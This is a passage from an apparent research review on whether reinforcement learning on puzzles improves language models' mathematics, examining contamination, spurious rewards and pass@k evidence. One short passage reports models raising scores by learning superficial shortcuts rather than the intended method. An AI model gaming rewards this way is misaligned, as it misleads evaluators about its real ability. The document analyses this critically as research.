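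They conclude that all of the gain in the Qwen3 models came from learning to combine facts. For Qwen3-1.7B, that conclusion seems too strong. Training on arithmetic problems raised its HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.67, but training with the format reward alone raised it to 0.64. With standard errors of about 0.02, most of the arithmetic gain could have come from formatting.

Other evidence suggests that the models became better at combining facts. MuSiQue includes the correct answer to each intermediate step, and these answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning as training went on, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. The models also improved on questions about new invented worlds, including questions with more steps than any in training.

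Imitation transferred much less well here than in the pencil-puzzle experiment. Qwen3-0.6B reached 77% accuracy on the arithmetic problems by copying worked solutions and 65% by reinforcement learning. But imitation raised its HotpotQA score only from 0.36 to 0.40, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.48. For Qwen3-1.7B, imitation lowered the HotpotQA score slightly. Imitation may have transferred less well here because a program wrote the arithmetic solutions from a fixed template, whereas DeepSeek Reasoner's puzzle solutions contained planning, checking and changes of approach that could also be useful in mathematics.

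The gains were less consistent in the larger models (4 and 7 billion parameters), which already did well on these tests. Because of limited memory, Kabra and colleagues trained these models with only 8 and 4 rollouts per question, instead of 16, which may partly explain the weaker results. For the smaller models, training on real questions of the same kind as the test still worked better than training on PhantomWiki.

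## Adding puzzles to models that also train on mathematics and code

Companies that train reasoning models already have plenty of mathematics and programming problems, so they only need to know whether adding puzzles to this data makes a model better, not whether Sudoku alone can improve its mathematics. They evidently care about the answer, because researchers at ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent, which all develop their own models, worked on three of the four main experiments.

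These experiments are harder to interpret than puzzle-only ones because a higher score may come from the puzzles, from the mathematics and code, or simply from more training. A comparison run without puzzles helps, but researchers have to decide what to keep equal. If both runs have the same number of steps, the puzzles replace some of the mathematics, and if both include the same amount of mathematics, the run with puzzles trains for longer.

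So far, puzzles have added only a point or two to mathematics scores when the comparison run also had plenty of fresh problems. The larger gains are over models that kept training on the same problems.

### Replacing some of the mathematics with puzzles

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus about 17,000 SynLogic puzzles. After the same number of training steps, the two copies had similar average scores on three mathematics tests, although the second had trained on only about half as much mathematics. The second copy also scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench, a test of logic, ciphers, puzzles and invented rules. This gain is less surprising, because SynLogic takes some of its task types from KOR-Bench.

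After equal amounts of mathematics, the copy that also trained on puzzles did better, which the paper describes as more efficient training. But that copy had trained for about twice as many steps. The two comparisons together suggest that, for this model, a puzzle improved the mathematics score about as much as another mathematics problem did.

This result may reflect the mathematics problems more than the puzzles. Wang and colleagues trained a model on copies of one problem and got nearly the same gain as from all 1,209, so additional mathematics problems may teach a small model very little. Training a third copy of the model on the mathematics problems plus 17,000 trivial exercises would show whether the puzzles had any special value.

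The result was similar for code. A model trained on 9,000 programming problems and 9,000 puzzles did better on coding tests than one trained on the same amount of code without puzzles, and it scored about 10 points higher on KOR-Bench.

The larger experiment trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Base for the same number of steps. One copy trained on mathematics and code, and another on 35,000 mathematics problems, 9,000 programming problems and 17,000 puzzles. GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 GPQA questions.

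| Test | Mathematics and code | With puzzles | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5% | 28.6% | +10.1 |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6% | 65.0% | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.2% | 57.5% | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5% | 35.8% | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.5% | 40.7% | +1.2 |

The two large gains are on tests whose task types SynLogic borrows. The gain on AIME is three more correct answers out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems), and the gain on GPQA Diamond is about five questions. Chance could easily explain either. Still, the model got no worse at mathematics or code even though puzzles made up 28% of the training problems, so adding them is worthwhile for a developer who also wants better logic scores.

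Puzzles improved the same base model far more when it trained on them alone. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 4.5% to 19.6%, and its MATH500 score from 68.6% to 82.0%. So puzzles added 15 points on AIME for a model with no other reinforcement learning, but only about one point for a model that was also training on mathematics and code. Apparently, the model could also learn most of what it learned from puzzles by training on the other problems. During the puzzle-only training, its answers grew to around 4,000 tokens and more often included phrases such as "recheck", habits that mathematics problems can also encourage.

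### When the old problems stop helping

Zeng and colleagues used their 400 RLVE-Gym environments to further train ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving. Other researchers had already trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and following instructions. Zeng and colleagues averaged the model's scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA, OlympiadBench, LiveCodeBench and BBEH.

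The average rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. A version that continued training on the original problems gained 0.49 points in 3,600 hours.

This shows that the model could still improve but had little left to learn from its old data. New mathematics problems might have worked just as well as puzzles, but no run in the experiment used them. The runs also differed in more than their data, because RLVE adapts the difficulty to the model and the other research team trained the continued version with its own settings. The old data already included logic problems, so the gain may come from greater variety and better-chosen difficulty as much as from the puzzles themselves.

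The result is useful to a developer whose data no longer improves the model, whatever the cause. The extra training added only about 5% to the time already spent on the model.

A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because both runs used new problems. Both started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to reason by imitation but had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. One copy trained on RLVE-Gym and the other on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, with the same settings and number of steps. The RLVE-Gym copy scored about 2 points higher on average across the six tests.

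Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since LiveCodeBench and BBEH test code and general logic, which DeepMath does not contain. But the RLVE-Gym copy also did better on OMEGA and OlympiadBench. On the two AIME exams the copies were about level, and the best score with RLVE-Gym was about one point higher. Generated problems therefore improved mathematical performance at least as much as a good mathematics dataset did. However, some RLVE-Gym environments are mathematics problems, such as finding antiderivatives or minimising polynomials, and OMEGA's problems are also generated by programs, from templates.

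Zeng and colleagues argue that their approach is also much cheaper than building DeepMath, which took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours. They don't estimate the cost of having experts write 400 environments by hand, so the size of the saving is unclear.

### Puzzles that language models write

*Scaling the Scaling Logic* describes a method, SSLogic, that avoids most of that manual work. It starts with 400 types of puzzle and has language-model agents write variations with new rules. In one original puzzle, bacteria on a 3 by 3 grid spread from a cell to one of its four neighbours once the cell holds at least three. In the new version, the grid is 6 by 6, bacteria can also spread diagonally, and a cell must hold ten before they spread.

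To catch mistakes, SSLogic runs three independently written solver programs and takes the majority answer. Five other agents then see only the puzzle's text and write code to solve it, and at least three must reach the same answer. In a sample of 100 attempts, 55 passed, at a cost of $1.18 per accepted puzzle type.

Two rounds of SSLogic produced 953 puzzle types. In a separate check of 100 new types, human reviewers judged 85 usable. In five of the others, all the programs followed a different rule from the one described in the text. SSLogic's checks catch many faults, but a developer would still train on some broken puzzles.

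The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for 240 steps on different data. The mathematics problems came from the 1983 to 2023 AIME exams, which do not overlap with the test exams.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.8% | 5.6% | 60.4% |
| Original puzzles | 13.8% | 11.0% | 77.1% |
| New puzzles | 17.3% | 14.0% | 80.8% |
| Old AIME problems | 26.5% | 15.2% | 83.5% |
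| Old AIME problems and new puzzles | 29.7% | 22.4% | 87.8% |

Adding the new puzzles to the AIME problems raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 5.4 points, even though it halved the share of mathematics in the training data. All five scores rose, and the MATH500 gain is about twice its standard error, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on another mixture, with ARC-AGI tasks and much less mathematics, produced lower mathematics scores than training on the AIME problems alone.

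But the comparison run had few distinct problems. The AIME included fewer than 1,000 problems in those years, and the researchers repeated them to fill a dataset of 31,342. Over 240 steps, the model given only mathematics trained on each problem more than 30 times. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 16.1% at step 160 to 15.2% at step 240, while the score of the model with puzzles rose from 19.2% to 22.4%. As with ProRL, adding new puzzles helped more than repeating old mathematics problems. A run with 15,671 new mathematics problems in place of the puzzles would show whether the benefit depended on using puzzles.

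Repetition may also explain part of the advantage of the new puzzles over the original ones, because there were 15,671 new problems and 5,718 original ones. Training on the new puzzles gave mathematics scores that were 3.0 points higher on average. When the researchers cut both sets to 236 problems, the difference shrank to 1.0 point.

The new puzzles also took more computing because they led the model to write longer answers. Over 240 steps it generated 1.30 billion tokens, compared with 1.09 billion with the original puzzles. The researchers therefore compared the two models after each had generated 1.09 billion tokens, which took about 210 steps with the new puzzles. Average accuracy was then 24.8% with the new puzzles and 23.1% with the original ones. This 1.7-point lead is about half the lead at equal steps, so the other half probably came from the extra computing. Since this comparison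 is between two sets of puzzles, it doesn't show how much of the 5.4-point gain from adding puzzles to mathematics would remain after the same adjustment.

The gains were smaller for a stronger model. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, gained an average of 1.6 points on the same five mathematics tests after training on the new puzzles and 1.4 after training on the original ones. The experiment did not include a copy of the model trained on more mathematics.

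### Enigmata and a large commercial model

For Enigmata, ByteDance Seed first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on puzzles and mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved. DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight solutions to each puzzle, and the team kept one correct solution, which gave 12,041 worked puzzles. The team combined these with 12,533 solved mathematics problems.

The paper describes an equal balance of puzzles and mathematics in the reinforcement learning, but its list of training data has about twelve puzzles for every mathematics problem, with 11,557 Enigmata puzzles, 9,094 ARC-AGI items and 1,738 AIME items. The ARC-AGI and AIME counts include repeats, because the team included each ARC-AGI task eight times and each AIME problem twice.

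| Stage | Enigmata puzzles | KOR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.6% | 54.7% | 16.6% |
| After imitation | 46.6% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 65.0% | 60.6% |

All of the gain on AIME came from imitation, which included thousands of worked mathematics solutions, so the puzzles should not get credit for it. Reinforcement learning, mostly on puzzles, then improved the puzzle scores and left AIME about where it was. ByteDance Seed says this preserved the model's mathematical ability, which is fair for the final model. But five other versions of the recipe, with different training orders or mixes of difficulty, did worse and scored between 48.0% and 58.8% on AIME, so training heavily on puzzles can evidently weaken a model's mathematics.

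The team says it saw no general benefit to mathematics and science at this size, so it tried a much larger model, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token. The researchers started from the version before reinforcement learning and repeated that stage with the same data plus 20,000 Enigmata puzzles, for a "comparable" number of steps. They then compared the result with the original Seed1.5-Thinking. BeyondAIME is a harder set of 100 mathematics problems.

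| Test | Original | With Enigmata | Change in points | Equivalent in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 87.5% | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.0% | 75.9% | +1.9 | 0.6 |
| BeyondAIME | 48.0% | 48.4% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3% | 78.1% | +0.8 | 1.6 |

ByteDance Seed calls this almost a "free lunch", because the puzzles cost little and every score rose. But the gains are tiny, amounting to less than one question on each of the mathematics tests. If the puzzles had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in sixteen. Training the same model twice can also produce differences of this size, and the team reports only one run with Enigmata. The result is decent evidence that 20,000 puzzles did not harm a strong model, but only weak evidence that they helped.

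The comparison run probably included puzzles too. According to VentureBeat's *Now it's TikTok parent ByteDance's turn for a reasoning AI*, the original model's reinforcement learning already included Sudoku and puzzles that use arithmetic to reach 24, with difficulty that adjusted as the model improved. If so, the experiment measures the effect of adding more kinds of puzzle to a model already trained on some. The first few thousand puzzles may have helped more than the next 20,000.

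Faults in Enigmata could also have hidden part of the benefit. Xu and colleagues found that some of its verifiers rejected valid solutions, so corrected puzzles might help a large model more than the originals did.

It is hard to learn from released models how much puzzles contribute. The list of training data for Seed1.5-Thinking shows that ByteDance considered puzzles worth including, but not what effect they had. To measure that, the company would have to repeat the reinforcement learning without puzzles, and the Enigmata paper reports no such run. The Enigmata team did most of its analysis on the 32B model because further experiments on the 200-billion-parameter model would have cost too much.

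## Contaminated tests and rewards unrelated to correctness

Many puzzle experiments start from a Qwen model and measure its mathematics on MATH500 or AIME 2024, but gains on these tests are hard to interpret. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, June 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ignored whether its answers were correct, and its MATH500 score still rose by more than 20 points. A similar rise after training on Sudoku therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the model learned anything from the puzzles.

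### Rewarding random and wrong answers

The researchers trained the model with GRPO on ordinary mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the rule that determined which rollouts earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500. The table shows the gains in percentage points, and a dash marks a figure that the researchers give only in a graph.

| What earned the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
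|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Chance (half of all rollouts) | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer inside the "boxed" command | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The wrong-answer reward used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and went only to rollouts that gave that answer. The random reward also worked when 0.1%, 30% or 70% of rollouts earned it, though at different speeds. When no rollout earned a reward, the model didn't change, because every advantage was zero.

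Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved reliably with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, improved with rewards based on correct answers or majority votes, but not with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. In their 2026 revision, they warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

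### How a random reward can favour existing habits

Clipping is probably why random rewards push the model in a particular direction in GRPO. It limits how far training can shift a token's probability before the model generates new rollouts. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average, because the advantages in each group add up to zero.

In these experiments, the limit on changes to a token's probability was 20%. Once the probability has risen by more than that, rollouts with positive advantages stop raising it, but rollouts with negative advantages can still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only rollouts with positive advantages still affect it. With random rewards, the upward and downward effects cancel out within the limits, so the net effect is to move probabilities outside the limits back toward them.

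This correction treats common and rare tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write, much as in Oertell and colleagues' experiment with two equally good actions.

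When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Some runs still improved a lot, apparently by chance, so a single run is not enough to tell whether random rewards help.

### Writing code that nobody runs

A model that drifts towards its existing habits improves only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues found a good habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, made up the output itself (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

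Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when its answer included code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If the extra code answers were as accurate as the earlier ones, this shift would add about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain from random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training.

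Code doesn't explain all of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any rollout containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised MATH500 scores by as much as before. Many of the wrong answers may have been close to the right ones, so this reward could still have favoured mostly sound reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math also improved when the researchers rewarded any answer that did not repeat the same text more than ten times.

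The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers, but it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Most of its improvement came from switching away from code. In both models, then, training could raise the score by changing which of its existing methods the model used.

### Memorised test problems

The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems, perhaps with their solutions, during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* checks for this by showing the model the first part of a problem and seeing whether it can write the rest word for word.

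One MATH500 problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question. The table shows how often four models exactly reproduced the rest of a problem when given its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
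|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 32.0% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 41.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's 3.8% suggests that few endings are easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a newer set of mathematics problems. This is hard to explain without contamination.

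It is less clear how much of the gain from random rewards comes from memory. A model that recognises a question may still work out the answer. Shao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it couldn't do by recalling the old answers. But when they rewrote problems around different stories, the model stopped using code, so it may depend on familiar wording.

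The results on newer exams fit the memory explanation better. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' pretraining, rewards for something other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024. However, the newer problems may also be less suited to the model's usual methods.

Part of the gain may not need training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.6% on MATH500 with its official chat template, the standard text that marks where the user's message begins and ends, but 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, so it may have learned mainly to handle a format that had lowered its score, though the two papers used somewhat different test settings. Training with correct rewards reached 78.5%, higher than either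 the 72.2% or the 70.8%.

### Arithmetic that nobody could have memorised

To remove the effect of memory, *Reasoning or Memorization?* used a program to generate arithmetic problems that combine whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, then tested each model on 300 new problems of the same kind.

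The answers often have many decimal places, so the model would seldom earn a reward for an exact match. The program instead gives partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,585.5, it earns about 0.75.

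With the accurate reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong-answer rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Giving higher rewards to worse answers made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed the accurate reward to improve, though it never beat its own best of 16.

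*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH500. The experiment supports this but can't fully rule out the other explanation, that training gets the model to switch to a better method. The arithmetic problems are new, but unlike MATH500 problems they also state the whole calculation, so a better method would help little. A fairer comparison would use new competition problems where the same habits help as on MATH500.

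Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, and give a mathematical model of how. They also note that their training datasets do not appear in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training sources. This is some evidence that the model had not memorised the training problems, but it could still have memorised the test problems.

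Even with new problems and correct rewards, a model can raise its score without learning the intended method. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two puzzle-like tasks: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Scores rose under several reward designs, but often because the model learned superficial shortcuts.

### Looking for recall inside the network

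*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, January 2026) added evidence from inside the models. The researchers first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the MATH500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, both rose. The researchers interpret the Qwen result as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

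They traced this shortcut mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network's 28. When they restored the original weights in part of these layers, accuracy on supposedly memorised MATH500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on problems the model had always solved barely changed.

The weak point is how they identified memorised problems. They counted any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include problems it solved through better formatting or luck. In this experiment, the original model already got 78% of these problems right, so it could probably solve many of them on some attempts.

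A more selective test gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Yan and colleagues built a detector for signs of memorisation, and it flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH500 problems. When they weakened the suspected shortcut on the flagged problems, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems.

So this test links only about 15% of the new successes to the shortcut. The true share could be higher, because Yan and colleagues found that later layers also hold some of the memorised information. But the experiment doesn't show that memorisation explains most of the gain.

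Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but more weakly. It could complete truncated problems, and its scores rose sharply after training that rewarded wrong answers. However, when the researchers copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, the middle layers did not stand out as they had in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama and OLMo showed no sign of memorisation.

### What this means for puzzle training

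None of these experiments involved training a model on puzzles and testing it on mathematics, so they don't prove that gains from puzzles are illusory. Random rewards on Sudoku would strengthen whatever the model usually does on Sudoku, which might not help with algebra.

Ordinary puzzle rewards also teach a model to finish its answers and format them correctly. Rewarding format alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 13.8 points. This may explain why puzzle training in *Can One Domain Help Others?* helped the Qwen2.5-7B base model much more than the instruction-tuned version.

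It isn't clear whether any puzzle study has included a control run with random rewards. Kabra and colleagues' format-only run comes close, but they tested it on questions about documents. The arithmetic experiment used random rewards on generated problems, but the model was tested only on more arithmetic.

The problem remains when models are tested on another subject. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, along with their starting models, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Under common scoring programs, some of which read only boxed answers, the average gain was 22.5 points. When Lyu scored the same answers with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text, the gain was 4.0 points.

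Lyu estimates that 82% of the gain came from format, or 77% when other language models read the answers. One of the four models started from Mistral-7B, so avoiding Qwen is not enough to avoid this error. However, almost none of the gain came from format for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe. Lyu's estimate strengthens the suspicion that Yang and colleagues' 18.5-point gain on GPQA after puzzle training came mostly from giving readable answers.

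The choice of test and model determines how serious these objections are:

- MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024 are poor tests of transfer for Qwen2.5 models and for the Qwen3 base models, which reproduce many of the problems.
- AIME 2025 and the May 2025 LiveMathBench largely avoid the memory objection for these models. They may not do so for models with more recent pretraining data.
- Newly generated problems avoid it for any model, as long as the training didn't use the same generator.
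- Llama3.1 and OLMo2 show little memorisation and rarely benefit from uninformative rewards, so gains on these models are more convincing.

Even on new problems, scores can rise because a model formats its answers better rather than because it reasons better. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues saw small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, and they suggest the model had learned to present its solutions better.

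By these standards, some of the best-known puzzle results are weak. Xie and colleagues' *Logic-RL* trained a Qwen2.5 model and tested it on AMC and AIME exams up to 2024. Shao and colleagues list it among the studies that other researchers should check on different models. SynLogic's puzzle-only result comes from testing Qwen2.5 on AIME 2024 and MATH500. Qwen gained far more than Llama on Reasoning Gym's mathematics exercises, which also fits the objection.

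Other puzzle results are more reliable. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, training on puzzles alone improved Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2025, a test the model shows no sign of having memorised. But the gain is only about two and a half questions, and part of it could come from better formatting.

Comparing two trained models is more informative, because training has had a chance to teach both the format and correct bad habits. In the same study, a model trained on old AIME problems and puzzles scored about 7 points higher on AIME 2025 than one trained on the old problems alone. Both were rewarded for readable, correct answers, so format is unlikely to explain the difference, though repetition of the old problems may explain part of it. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' model trained on RLVR-style puzzle environments did better on OMEGA than one trained on new mathematics problems.

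Maniparambil and colleagues also got a positive result outside the Qwen family in their pencil-puzzle experiment. They used an OLMo3 model and olympiad problems from printed sources, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation. However, the model had first learned from DeepSeek Reasoner's solutions.

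## Whether training adds ability or brings out what was already there

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new skills or mostly makes it use existing ones more reliably. If the model learns nothing new, puzzle training can't give it mathematical abilities it didn't gain in pretraining, and the choice of starting model matters more than the choice of puzzles.

### Starting models with many attempts

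Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave starting models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva-MATH, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

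In one experiment, they followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
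| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, accuracy with one attempt nearly tripled, but the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 43. The last 150 training steps raised accuracy with one attempt (pass@1) by only 1.2 points and lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) by 2.7 points.

The trained model also mostly solved problems that the starting model could solve. On AIME 2024, a starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can add new ways of reasoning and that current RLVR doesn't.

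Their models were trained fairly briefly on mathematics and code, which pretraining had covered well. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

### Longer training on more varied problems

ProRL (2025) trained R1-Distill-1.5B for much longer, producing the small model that Zeng and colleagues later trained on puzzles. The data included Reasoning Gym tasks, and the training method was a version of GRPO with several additions meant to keep the model's answers varied. ProRL reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling. It argued that earlier studies had looked mainly at subjects in which the starting model was already well trained.

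Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models again, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. On nine Reasoning Gym tasks, the starting model caught up when given enough attempts. In a hard graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a one-dimensional version of ARC, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. On three more, the starting model overtook it. When counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

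Across mathematics, code, science and factual questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. These counts exclude the Reasoning Gym tasks, where ProRL's developers had reported some of their most striking gains. They are good evidence that long training narrowed what the model could do outside puzzles, but they don't refute the claim about puzzles.

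That claim was exaggerated by formatting problems, though. Wu and colleagues found that the Reasoning Gym verifiers often rejected the starting model's answers because of their format, such as a fraction in mathematical markup or digits without spaces. After they clarified the prompts and accepted these formats, ProRL still led on the three tasks. But ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym data, so those gains mostly show that it learned puzzles, not that training on puzzles improved anything else.

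Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides could be right about different stages of training. Early on, training reinforces the correct approaches the model already samples often, while a better but rare approach hardly ever comes up. Once the usual approaches are close to their maximum probability, they gain probability more slowly, and occasional successes with the rare approach can start to shift probability toward it. This is plausible in theory, but when Wu and colleagues tracked a small model through 300 steps of training on mathematics, its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, with most of the loss in the second half. Perhaps 300 steps was too few to reach the later stage, but the ProRL model was trained for far longer and still lost more questions than it gained.

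### Lucky guesses and very rare answers

Random guessing alone would solve almost every AIME problem within 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts on AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for ProRL, a difference of three questions. Guessing could easily explain this difference, especially since ProRL's final answers vary less and so include fewer lucky ones.

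Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading every correct answer to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge. These samples are small, but the pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. On three programming benchmarks, the first version of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole reversal.

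Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model *can't* solve a problem. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so in principle it could produce any answer. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%. After 16,384 failures, the rate could still be nearly 0.02%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

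A model may rarely solve a problem even if it often gets each step right. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. The ability is new to anyone using the model, although the model could already do each step some of the time. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call this, and the more useful question is whether training can combine skills that the model has only separately.

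### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up skills. They gave meaningless names like func_16 to 25 functions that change text, for example by reversing it or removing repeated letters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function did by imitating its own correct answers. It then trained by reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row, without seeing the definitions. The test used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

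After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never been trained on chains that long. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on these longer chains near zero. Training the model to imitate correct answers to the same two-function problems did little better, never exceeding 2.6% on chains of three. Sun and colleagues had trained their models on each skill only in isolation, which Yuan and colleagues think explains why those models improved so little on OMEGA's combined problems.

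The experiment also tested transfer to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, on which none of the models had reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic task by imitation solved about 17% of three-number problems. Adding reinforcement learning on single text functions raised this to 20%, and including two-function chains raised it to 35%. A model with the same training on chains but no Countdown basics failed completely. This is some of the clearest evidence that practice on one artificial task can help with another, and that the model must already have the second task's basic skills.

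It is less clear that combining functions was a new skill. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the failures on three-function chains came from ignoring the chain altogether, often by discussing just one function. The model had just trained on about 116,000 single-function examples, so reinforcement learning may partly have undone a habit that this training created. Yuan and colleagues also point out that on chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. But a lead can also grow when training makes a rare success more common. If one model succeeds 1% of the time and another 0.1%, the gap is about 1 point with one attempt, 54 with 100 and 37 with 1,000, and it closes only after thousands of attempts.

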